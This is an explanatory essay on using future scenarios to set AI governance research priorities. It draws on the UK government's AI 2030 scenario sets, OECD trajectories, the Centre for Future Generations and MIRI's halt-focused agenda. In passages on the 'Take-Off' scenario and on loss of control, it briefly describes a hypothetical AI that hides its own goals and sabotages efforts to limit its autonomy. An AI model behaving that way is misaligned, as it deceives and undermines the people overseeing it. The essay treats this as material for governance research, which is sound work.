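# Using Future Scenarios to Set AI Governance Research Priorities

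## Research agendas, forecasts and scenarios

Scenario-based prioritisation is a way of choosing which research questions to work on first when the future is uncertain. A group describes a few ways events might unfold, asks what decision-makers would need to know in each, and ranks the resulting questions. Military planners began using scenarios in the 1950s, and oil companies followed around 1970. Some groups in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development of AI, now use scenarios more narrowly, to decide how to assign a small number of researchers.

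Research capacity is very small relative to the number of open questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400. Barnett and Scher work on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and expect their team to make progress on only a small subset of the questions.

One of Barnett and Scher's questions is how governments could monitor the computing power they know about, to check that nobody is using it to break an international halt on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Barnett and Scher mark the question as helpful in three of their four scenarios and leave the column for light regulation blank. If governments negotiate a halt, research on verification could decide whether they sign, since a state has little reason to stop if it can't tell whether its rivals have stopped. If governments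 instead leave AI companies mostly alone, there is no halt to verify, and years of work may go unused. But verification methods probably take years to develop, so a team that waits to see whether a halt is coming may start too late.

### Predictions, forecasts and scenarios

A research agenda is a published list of questions that a group thinks are worth answering, usually in some order of priority. The order depends partly on beliefs about the future, which people can state in several ways.

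A prediction is an unqualified claim, such as "the United States and China will sign a halt before 2035". A probability forecast attaches a number to the claim, such as a 5% chance that they will sign. If they do sign, that alone doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. To judge her forecasting, one has to check whether, across many forecasts, the things she rates at 5% happen about one time in twenty.

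A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, presented as plausible rather than as a prediction. A scenario about a halt would describe how the two governments reached it, including what alarmed them, who made the first offer and what they agreed to inspect. A scenario set is a small group of contrasting scenarios, usually three to six, meant to be used together. A set can be useful even if several of its futures never happen, provided that thinking about them improved somebody's choices. Scenarios are hard to refute because they don't have to come true to be useful.

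Some scenarios explore what could happen. The writer starts from the present, varies the things nobody can foresee, and traces the consequences. Other scenarios start with a desired outcome, and the writer works backwards to the steps that would have to come first. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, uses the term "theories of victory" for accounts of how the world might avert an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent disempowerment or a lasting dystopia. The group argues that it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many bad ones. It also wants the outcome to last, because a world that reduces the risk of catastrophe to 1% a year and holds it there still faces about a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

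An exploratory scenario raises questions about what people would need to know if it happened, while working backwards from a goal identifies what nobody yet knows how to do. MIRI's four scenarios mix these approaches, since Barnett and Scher want the halt and consider the other three paths reckless. This affects research priorities because a group may devote much of its agenda to a goal it wants, even if it thinks the goal is unlikely.

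A team with a trustworthy forecast would need scenarios much less, because it could do most of its research for the most likely future. Teams have reason to use scenarios under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. The roll of a die is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone accepts the same six outcomes and the same odds.

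AI looks like a case of deep uncertainty on at least some of the questions that matter. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The participants had incentives to persuade each other, debated for months and exchanged millions of words, but the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI did not converge. Forecasting is difficult here partly because forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, and there has never been a transition to transformative AI. Numerical forecasts may still be useful, and researchers disagree about whether scenarios should carry probabilities.

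### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A set of scenarios will suggest far more questions than a team can take on, so the team also needs a rule for choosing among them. A common one comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of it, developed a three-part test in the early 2010s for choosing causes. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later presented the test as a product of three ratios:

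$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra resources}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{proportional rise in resources}} \times \frac{\text{proportional rise in resources}}{\text{extra resources}}$$

The ratios on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the quantity on the left, which is the good that one more researcher or dollar would do. One extra researcher adds 20% to a field of five people but only 0.2% to a field of 500, so the same person usually achieves more in a more neglected field.

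Research questions need slightly different definitions, because a partial answer may be useless to the person who has to decide. Importance means how much better decisions would turn out in a given scenario if someone answered the question. Tractability means the chance that a given amount of research yields a usable answer before the decision it serves. Neglectedness means how little work other people are already putting into the question. Because tractability includes a deadline, an excellent design for verifying a halt counts as a failure if it is finished a year after talks collapsed for lack of one.

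Of importance, tractability and neglectedness, importance usually varies most between scenarios. Verification research, for example, could matter enormously in scenarios where a halt is a real option and very little in others. Tractability also varies, though probably less (chips are easier to study when chipmakers cooperate). Neglectedness depends mostly on how much work is being done now, and it changes as other groups read the same agendas and start work.

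### From RAND to Shell

SRI's *Scenario planning*, a short history from a research institute that helped to formalise the technique, gives the usual account, in which it began with Herman Kahn at RAND, the think tank that worked on American nuclear strategy. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, attributes Kahn's turn to scenarios to a growing distrust of calculation. He was an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the odds of an outcome by playing a situation out many times with random numbers. He came to think that analysts often had to simplify a problem so heavily to compute it that the result was worth less than a sensible judgement about the real thing. In a 1957 RAND survey, he and Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical" uncertainty, which comes from chance fluctuations and can be calculated, from "real" uncertainty, which comes from people's differing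 assumptions and objectives and cannot. Kahn used scenarios to deal with the second kind. They were plausible stories that traced, step by step, how a hypothetical situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which from 1964 charged companies between $5,000 and $25,000 to join a programme of reports and seminars on the future. His best-known set of scenarios had a "surprise-free" baseline running thirty-three years ahead, which he conceded was very unlikely to come true, and several variations on it.

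Shell's planners had read Kahn, and they adapted the technique for running a company. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes a first trial at Shell's French company, where he then worked. The planners combined two large unknowns, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. These gave managers little help because they only restated known uncertainties. The planners made more progress when they separated what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. Heavy rain upriver, for example, will later cause a flood downriver. Shell tried scenario planning in 1971 alongside its old forecasting system, extended it in 1972 and recommended it across the group in 1973. In September 1972 the planners showed top management one family of scenarios with an oil supply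 disruption in 1975, and another designed to show how many unlikely things would have to go right for business to continue as before. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. The editors who introduced the article wrote that Shell's management was prepared for the crisis, if not for its timing, but Wack himself reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He thought the 1973 set did better, though by his own account the oil embargo that October helped persuade managers. Fosbrook calls any direct link to better strategy or profits at Shell questionable, and attributes much of the method's fame to a business press with an interest in selling it. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), prediction was never really the aim at Shell. That may be true, but it leaves unclear how an outsider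 could tell whether the method worked.

### Scenarios in AI governance

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for forecasting, was an early call for scenario work on AI. It noted how little public work mapped the paths the technology might take. The study used the Delphi technique, also invented at RAND, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the second round, in which they scored questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The first questionnaire also asked for important topics that others neglected, so the study touched on all three parts of the test, but the experts scored only importance and feasibility.

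| What the experts scored | Mean importance | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| What are the most probable AI development scenarios? | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| How do we identify the most plausible paths to various transformative AI systems? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Average for all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |
| Scenario analysis, as a method | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Average for all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

The experts apparently thought that writing scenarios was easy enough (4.1 for feasibility) and that finding out which ones were probable was hard (2.8). Only eight or nine people rated each scenario item, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The 1.3-point gap in feasibility is harder to attribute to noise, although methods scored somewhat higher than questions on feasibility overall. The gap fits the argument from deep uncertainty fairly well, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues use that phrase for the problem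 of quantifying the risks from very powerful AI.

However, they wanted scenario work to support forecasting by finding likely routes to transformative AI, generating targets worth forecasting, and explaining forecasts to policymakers. They did not propose sorting governance questions by scenario. Convergence Analysis later came closer, recommending that AI governance researchers test their strategies against several plausible futures and use the exercise to identify the right questions to forecast. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher organized a full agenda of governance questions by scenario.

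### The steps of the method

In outline, a team that uses scenarios to set its research priorities does four things.

1. Build the scenarios. The team picks out its critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose values nobody knows, and writes a small set of contrasting scenarios around them. Whether governments will cooperate on AI is an obvious candidate.
2. List the questions. For each scenario the team asks who will have to decide what, and what those people would need to know by then. Verification enters the list here, because in any scenario with a halt somebody has to decide whether to trust the other side's word.
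3. Rank the questions. The team judges how important each question is within each scenario, how tractable it is and how many others are working on it, and then combines the judgements across the set. Combining them requires a scenario weight, the share of influence that each scenario gets in the ranking, whether or not the team calls it a probability. A team that declines to choose weights and simply averages has given every scenario the same one.
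4. Revise. The team names signposts in advance, observable events or measurements that would show which scenario the world is moving towards, and redoes the ranking when one appears. If two leading AI powers opened formal talks on a halt, verification would move up the list, and the tractability score would need another look as well, since the talks would set a deadline.

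## Building a small set of scenarios

The choice of scenarios limits which research priorities can emerge, because a question that matters in none of them will never rank highly. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built a set in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the procedure, which drew on over 70 experts from industry, universities and government.

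### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The team used desk research and workshops to identify 27 candidate critical uncertainties, including whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and whether countries would bring their supply chains home. It then grouped these into five: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far governments would cooperate.

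The team kept a separate list of trends that experts felt surer about: the most advanced models would keep improving for a few years, a handful of companies would stay at or near the front, and AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation. All five scenarios assume these trends, which are much like the "predetermined" events in Wack's account of Shell. They are a good source of questions worth answering whichever scenario comes closest to the truth.

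For each critical uncertainty, the team then wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, one outcome is that large technology companies own most of the leading models and sell access over the internet. The other is that start-ups and open-source developers have many more of the leading models, and people often run models on their own machines. GO-Science concedes that a two-way split is unrealistic, but it makes the possibilities countable, since five uncertainties give $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

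Thirty-two scenarios were too many to read, so the team removed combinations whose parts did not fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the team settled on five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. The team waited until then to write the narratives, restore the detail it had stripped out, and score each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The final set ranges from "AI Disappoints", where progress is slower than investors hoped, to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", where one system may have become too general for anyone to test fully.

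The vote looks like the weakest step. People vote for scenarios they find interesting, and several of these may be similar. The team needs a good set, and 13 candidates can form 1,287 different sets of five.

### Ruling out combinations in pairs

The cut from 32 to 13 used general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with several variables that can't be put into an equation. The analyst lists the variables and their possible values, then checks whether each pair of values from different variables could exist together. If a pair couldn't, the analyst removes every combination that contains it.

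The experts at GO-Science's workshops thought that wide use fitted best with safe systems, because people and businesses are unlikely to trust unsafe ones. As an illustration, if a team turned this tendency into a rule, it would cross out every combination that pairs "less safe" with "higher use". The rule fixes two of the five uncertainties, and the other three can still go either way, so it would remove $2^3 = 8$ of the 32 combinations and leave 24. Getting down to 13 would take at least three crossed-out pairs, because two can remove at most 16.

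With only five uncertainties, each with two outcomes, checking pairs of outcomes saves no work because there are 40 pairs and only 32 full combinations, although it is easier to think about two things at once than five. Checking pairs does save work on larger problems. Nine uncertainties with two outcomes each have 144 pairs and 512 combinations.

The same pair shows how the technique can mislead. No scenario in the 2023 set combines high use with poor safety, but GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes one that does, called "Take-Off". In it, an arms race between the United States and China leads people to dismiss safety concerns and hand critical systems over to AI. Rivalry between governments can therefore lead to high use even when trust is low. A strict rule against combining the two would have excluded the most dangerous scenario in the newer set.

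One remedy is to check triplets as well. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did this for a set of scenarios it built from nine yes-or-no variables between August 2024 and April 2025. One variable was whether a single developer was at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and another was whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. If the front-runner is an American company, the answers can't both be yes. But if governments have signed an agreement to coordinate AI development, the front-runner could be an international consortium, and both can be yes. The team therefore ruled out the pair only where there was no agreement.

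That exclusion is close to pure logic, but others depend on contestable forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments in any world without automated AI research, which it defined as AI agents able to make AI research at least three times faster. This removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The Centre reasoned that governments probably wouldn't treat AI as a national security priority without gains on that scale. This seems doubtful, because governments could race towards AI capabilities that they only expect. The United States launched the Manhattan Project in 1942, before anyone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction.

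The team dropped some combinations for reasons unrelated to consistency. It left out worlds with powerful open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) but no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers than worlds with misuse. That may be a fair way to save space, but anyone reusing the set should know which futures were left out as impossible and which as less relevant.

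### The 2026 UK set

For the update, GO-Science used the same method but treated AI's effect on jobs and how widely people use AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six critical uncertainties. Each has a five-point scale, and the new set again contains five scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
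| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, though they outperform humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3, systems match most humans at most cognitive tasks, and at 5 they outperform experts at virtually all of them.

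Two of the three capability levels have two scenarios each, so researchers can compare futures that differ in other ways. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and allied governments agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but firms replace large numbers of workers and two American companies dominate the market. If a research question matters in only one of these scenarios, the reason can't be a difference in capability.

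### Designs with one, two or nine variables

Many scenario exercises use a much simpler design, the two-by-two matrix. Planners choose two critical uncertainties, give each two values and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. For example, the World Economic Forum's 2026 scenarios for jobs combine the pace of AI progress with how prepared workers are to use it.

| | Few workers are prepared | Most workers are prepared |
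|---|---|---|
| **AI progress is very fast** | Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| **AI progress is gradual** | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

The matrix is easy to remember and covers every combination of its two variables, so nobody has to vote on which combinations to keep. If training research looks valuable in the left-hand column and not in the right, a reader can see why. But the writer has to leave out all other uncertainties, hold them constant or settle them separately in each story. These axes don't cover cooperation between governments, for example. A matrix can also be uninformative if the planners choose obvious axes, as Shell's planners did in their first trial in France.

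At the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, used a single variable, the pace of AI progress. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts (mostly computer scientists) and extrapolated past trends to make the scenarios more concrete. One chart, for example, shows each scenario as a path in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability. The four scenarios differ mainly in what AI can do on its own in 2030:

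- **Progress stalls.** AI remains at roughly its late-2025 level. It does some tasks in moments that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with only general direction.
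- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals by itself, though robots still largely lag behind people.

When Hobbs and colleagues asked the nine experts what they expected by 2030, the answers fell in the two middle scenarios, but all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The paper adds eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", because abilities may not improve together. Even with these variants, the set doesn't cover every possibility. For example, progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop, which would begin like one scenario and end like another.

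The OECD scenarios describe carefully what AI can do, but a governance team would have to combine their four levels of progress with at least one political variable before using them to rank research. Two worlds with equally capable AI may need very different research if one government controls the AI in the first and fifty companies sell it in the second.

The Centre for Future Generations instead started with 25 variables. It narrowed them to nine by asking whether a change in each would alter major decisions, such as billions of dollars of investment, international agreements or the priorities of safety research, and whether each was reasonably independent of the others. It left out job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. GO-Science gave job losses their own scale in 2026, which is also defensible because it writes for every government department, including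 those that would have to deal with the unemployment.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, set precise thresholds for the nine variables behind *The future of AI*. For example, an international safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits on developing AI above some threshold. After removing some combinations of these variables, the team grouped the rest into ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts, none of them directly from the AI industry. The final set has five narratives with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-Off. Although the team used nine variables to build the scenarios, the report arranges them by only two: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or many compete.

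Scenarios that share a beginning but end differently suit research planning well. In Plateau, one company does a huge training run in 2027. In the first ending, the results disappoint, investors leave, and society adapts at a comfortable pace. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability. By December 2027, outsiders have stripped out its safeguards, and automated hacking spreads. A team working in 2026 can't know which ending will happen, but it can see that research on protecting open-weight models from tampering would have to be ready before the model comes out. A two-by-two matrix usually describes only where the world ends up, so a team couldn't get this deadline from it. The dates are invented and useful mainly for showing the order of events.

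None of the OECD, GO-Science's 2026 report or the Centre for Future Generations says how likely its scenarios are.

### Scenarios that change which questions matter

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) summarises the standard criteria scenario planners use to judge their work. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it should challenge conventional expectations. The scenarios in a set should also differ from one another in structure, rather than being variations on one base case.

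Two scenarios are usefully different if a team would rank its research questions differently in each. If a hopeful and a gloomy account of the same events lead to the same research, the team needs only one of them.

For a team that studies work, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, two scenarios from the 2026 UK set, are close to being a single scenario. In both, firms start automating many jobs that can be done remotely in 2029, entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. The team would want to know which jobs will last, how to support people who can't find work, and what governments can tax when wages shrink. The economy is weak in Transformation Economy and grows quickly in Take-Off, which affects how much support a government could afford, but the team's questions would be nearly the same.

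For a team that studies loss of control, Transformation Economy and Take-Off are very different scenarios. In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally act as their operators intend. In Take-Off, the leading system has acquired goals of its own, hides them, and sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. How to detect hidden goals might be the most important question in Take-Off and a much less urgent one in Transformation Economy. So whether a set is diverse depends on who is using it, and a team that borrows scenarios should check whether they differ on the questions it studies.

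Near-duplicate scenarios distort a ranking. Suppose a team that studies work has five scenarios, and two of them describe mass unemployment. If all five get equal weight, mass unemployment gets two fifths of the total weight, although nobody decided that it deserved so much. The team could merge the two scenarios or have them share the weight of one.

Scores are a poor guide to which scenarios are duplicates. In the 2023 set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" differ by a total of 11 points across the five uncertainties, the second-largest gap among the ten pairs. But GO-Science merged them when it revised the set because they overlapped. Anyone can download powerful models in one scenario, and a few companies control them in the other, but both involve very capable AI that might not do what people want. This similarity probably mattered more to users than all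 the differences in the scores.

A set can also fail by never varying the factor a team cares about. Global cooperation was one of the five critical uncertainties in 2023, but no scenario in that set scored above 3 out of 5 on it, so research on verifying an international halt would have looked marginal in all five scenarios. This was partly because GO-Science wanted difficult futures for testing policies, so it excluded largely favourable ones and any new action by the British government. The 2026 set has a cooperative scenario, Augmented Growth, in which countries suspect each other of cheating on shared safety standards and can't easily check. Research on verification would rank much higher in that scenario than in Slow Burn.

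A team can test a set of scenarios with little effort before adopting it. For example, it could estimate how important ten research questions it already knows well would be in each scenario. If the ten estimates are almost the same in two scenarios, one of those scenarios is probably redundant. If a question is equally important in every scenario, the set can't help the team decide when to work on it, although the question may still be excellent.

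### Why sets stay small

Time and readers' patience both limit the number of scenarios. Workshops usually produce three to five narratives, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, because a small group can consider only a limited number of factors in a meeting. The Centre for Future Generations set itself a maximum of ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming policymakers.

Ranking research adds work that readers of the scenarios don't see, because somebody has to judge how important each question is in each scenario. For an agenda the size of Barnett and Scher's, with about 400 questions, five scenarios require about 2,000 judgements. Keeping all 13 of GO-Science's shortlisted combinations would require 5,200, and the original 32 would require 12,800. A team could reduce the work by grouping similar questions, but each extra scenario would still add to it.

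Users may shrink a set further. Britain's health department used only three of the five 2026 scenarios, the ones with the most capable AI. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and wanted to know how the health and care system should use it. This choice may be sensible, but it turns a critical uncertainty into an assumption. The exercise could no longer show whether a plan would fail if AI turned out to be less capable than expected.

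Six uncertainties on five-point scales allow $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, so a set of five scenarios leaves out nearly all of them. Most of the missing combinations matter little because they are incoherent or almost identical to one the team kept. The more serious problem is that, with so few scenarios, some variables change together. Take-Off is the only UK scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and it also has the lowest scores for security and global cooperation. If a question ranks highly only in Take-Off, a reader can't tell whether extreme capability, insecure systems or hostile governments made it important. A sixth scenario with equally capable AI and cooperative governments would help separate these causes. Researchers could also use it to ask how countries could jointly control such systems, which the current scenarios hardly address.

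### Generating scenarios by computer

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried to get around limited workshop time by having a program generate the scenarios. An analyst describes the present situation and lists possible events, along with what each requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the drivers (the outcomes that distinguish one future from another) and sets a maximum number of events. The program then searches for every combination of driver outcomes that a permitted sequence of events can reach and returns one scenario for each.

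Like morphological analysis, the program checks whether the parts of an end state fit together, but it also checks the sequence of events leading there. In a simplified version of Shell's oil crisis scenario, a cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Each event is possible when it occurs, but the embargo would still be in force after the split, and a divided cartel couldn't maintain it, so the program rejects the sequence. A workshop may also drift towards likely or familiar futures, whereas the program doesn't favour them.

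In the main test, the researchers modelled six countries using data on their relations at the start of 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible outcomes. Allowing at most five events, the program found eight of these outcomes. Five pairs went to war in at least one of the eight, and these included all three wars that actually broke out among the countries by the start of 2026. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But beating chance is easy, because anyone could start with the pairs that were already hostile. The researchers also chose the countries and rules after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced those choices. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red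 Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

The rules are hard to write for AI governance. Rules about war can draw on many past wars and on news databases that record how countries treat each other, but no government has ever negotiated a halt to AI development, and experts disagree about which events could lead to one. A program removes the bias towards familiar stories but keeps any bias in its rules. If the rules exclude a race between governments without automated AI research, the program will never produce a scenario that contains one.

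Polyscene also treats two scenarios as different when their drivers end differently, which doesn't guarantee that they call for different research. A computer could look for differences in research priorities more directly, without a model of world politics. Suppose a team estimated the importance of 20 test questions in each of GO-Science's 13 shortlisted combinations, making 260 estimates in all. A simple program could then compare all 1,287 possible sets of five and find the one in which the ranking of the questions differs most between scenarios. People would still have to decide which futures were plausible and make the estimates, but they would no longer need to pick the final five by vote.

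## Turning scenarios into research questions

Barnett and Scher's agenda is probably the most detailed attempt in AI governance to derive research questions from scenarios. They started with other people's accounts of how advanced AI might go and tried to make the vaguer ones concrete, whereas GO-Science built its scenarios by combining uncertainties. Their four scenarios differ mainly in what governments do. In all of them, AI will far surpass human experts unless something stops it, so none resembles GO-Science's Slow Burn.

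### MIRI's four scenarios

In Off Switch and Halt, the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, countries first build an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They may later use it to impose a halt, which could last for decades. Barnett and Scher separate the two because governments don't currently want a halt, but might agree to keep the option open.

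In the US National Project scenario, the American government takes increasing control of domestic AI development and races to build artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than expert humans at all cognitive tasks. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could effectively challenge it. Barnett and Scher base this scenario on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

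In Light-Touch, companies stay in charge and the government intervenes little, though it might help them protect their models from theft. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda still described this as similar to the situation in April 2026. Some people hope such a world could protect itself through defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in technologies that block attacks. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

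In Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China keep each other's AI weak by threatening to interfere with any project they consider dangerous. They might use cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, destroy data centres. The threat works only if each country can detect and disrupt a rival's project before the rival gains a decisive advantage.

Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate each scenario on four risks: loss of control to AI, misuse, war, and the world getting stuck with bad values or an authoritarian regime. Off Switch and Halt is the only scenario without a "high" rating on any of them. The scenarios could equally be called strategies, since each is something governments might choose to do.

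### Deriving questions from a scenario

Barnett and Scher ask roughly the same four questions about each scenario: what would make it viable, what could break it, how it could end well, and how the world could move from it to something safer. The table gives a shortened example of each.

| Scenario | What would make it viable? | What could break it? | How would it end? | How could the world leave it? |
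|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | What would persuade governments to build an off switch? | How quickly could a country secretly make its own AI chips? | When could a closely monitored AI project safely continue? | – |
| US National Project | How can the US measure its lead over China? | How could the two countries avoid war during the race? | What would a decisive strategic advantage look like? | How would the project realise that its strategy was too dangerous? |
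| Light-Touch | Can defensive technology prevent catastrophes? | What could reduce racing between companies? | What would a stable world with many AI powers look like? | What would lead the US to nationalise AI development or build an off switch? |
| Threat of Sabotage | Can each country see what the other is building? | Will sabotage stop working as defences improve? | Is the standoff stable? | What would lead rivals to replace threats with an agreement? |

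The questions about a halt show how working backwards from a goal can turn a problem about treaties into a technical research question. One way to verify a halt is to monitor AI chips, which are easy to count and come from a concentrated supply chain. To decide which chips to monitor, governments need to know how much computing power dangerous AI requires. That amount falls as algorithms improve, so researchers need to measure how quickly algorithms are improving, which a small team could start doing now.

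Barnett and Scher also divide a halt into stages, which helps show what can wait. The stages are a response to any emergency, a short-term pause of months to years, and a moratorium of years or longer. They leave most questions about what to do during the moratorium for later, because they expect many more people to be working on the problem once a pause has begun. They also ask which parts of an off switch countries would have to build well in advance and which they could put together at short notice. The answer would help set priorities, because research on the first group is more urgent.

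The last column of the table contains questions that researchers might miss if they treated the scenarios as separate end states. For example, Barnett and Scher ask which modest steps under light regulation, such as export controls or rules requiring companies to report what they are building, would make it easier to create an off switch later. They have sections or questions on how to leave each of the three scenarios they dislike, but no matching section on moving from a halt to one of those three.

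### Labels instead of scores

With about 400 questions, the agenda needs some way of separating the urgent from the merely interesting. Barnett and Scher use five labels:

- A star marks a question they consider especially important. Starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects.
- F (future) means that the question isn't currently tractable but may become so, although early work can still be useful.
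- NC (not concrete) means that the item is too broad to be a specific project.
- GOV means that people inside the US government are best placed to do the work.
- DEV means that AI developers are.

An item can have more than one label. For example, the question of how countries could verify that monitoring features built into chips contain no backdoors is labeled both GOV and F, because it would need government involvement and only matters if countries decide they want such features. "Figure out what is morally good for the universe" is labeled both NC and F.

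The star is a judgement about importance, while F and NC are mostly about tractability. GOV and DEV are about who can do the work, which the three-part test leaves out. For example, an outside researcher could study past cases of sabotage between countries, but much of the relevant information is probably classified. No label covers neglectedness, although Barnett and Scher sometimes mention it in the text. They write, for instance, that very little work exists on ways to control AI other than through chips and security.

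A team outside government could use the labels as a filter, keeping the starred questions and dropping any marked NC, F, GOV or DEV. If 40% of 400 questions have or inherit a star, about 160 would remain before the team drops any for their other labels. The remaining questions would still be unranked, because Barnett and Scher give no numerical scores and don't say which starred question should come first.

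### How many scenarios each question serves

Barnett and Scher sort the main starred questions by scenario. For each of 18 questions, they mark whether an answer would be very helpful or medium helpful in each scenario, and leave the space blank otherwise. The wording below is shortened.

| Starred question | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project | Light-Touch | Threat of Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
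| How is the computing power needed for frontier AI changing? | Very | Very | Medium | Medium |
| Can governments control AI by controlling chips? | Very | Very | – | – |
| What is the detailed design of an off switch? | Very | Medium | – | – |
| What would build a shared understanding of the risks and support for an off switch? | Very | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| What is a suitable plan for an AI emergency? | Very | Very | Very | Medium |
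| How can governments monitor the computing power they know about? | Very | Medium | – | Medium |
| How can developers protect algorithmic secrets? | Very | Very | Medium | Very |
| What could control AI other than chips and security? | Very | Very | – | – |
| What will future models be able to do? | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| How is the cost of running AI changing? | Medium | – | – | Medium |
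| How large is the US lead? | Medium | Very | Medium | Medium |
| How could a national project bring in other AI projects? | Medium | Very | – | – |
| Which safety research should a national project hand to AI systems first? | – | Very | Medium | – |
| What safety plan would let a project either succeed or notice that it should stop? | Medium | Very | Very | – |
| What could reduce racing between nations? | Medium | Very | – | Medium |
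| How might a national project gain a decisive strategic advantage? | – | Very | – | Very |
| How would a national project realise that its strategy is too dangerous? | – | Very | – | – |
| What could reduce racing between companies under light regulation? | Medium | – | Very | – |

A robust question is worth answering in all or most of the scenarios, and a contingent question is worth answering mainly in one. The number of robust questions among the 18 depends heavily on how much a medium mark counts.

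| Number of scenarios | Questions marked very or medium helpful | Questions marked very helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 3 | 2 |
| Two | 8 | 5 |
| One | 1 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

Half of the questions serve at least three scenarios if any mark counts, and only one serves a single scenario. If only "very helpful" marks count, half serve a single scenario and none serves all four. The question of how to monitor known computing power is robust by the first standard but contingent by the second. A team that wants to hedge would probably start with emergency plans and algorithmic secrets, the only two questions marked "very helpful" in three scenarios.

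Barnett and Scher mark more questions as helpful for US National Project than for any other scenario, even though they call it reckless. The count is 16, with 12 marked very helpful, compared with 15 and 8 for the halt they prefer. This is partly because they want to make a project they oppose somewhat safer, or persuade it to stop. The two scenarios also share 13 helpful questions. Keeping advanced AI from spreading, for example, would preserve an American lead and leave fewer developers to include in a halt.

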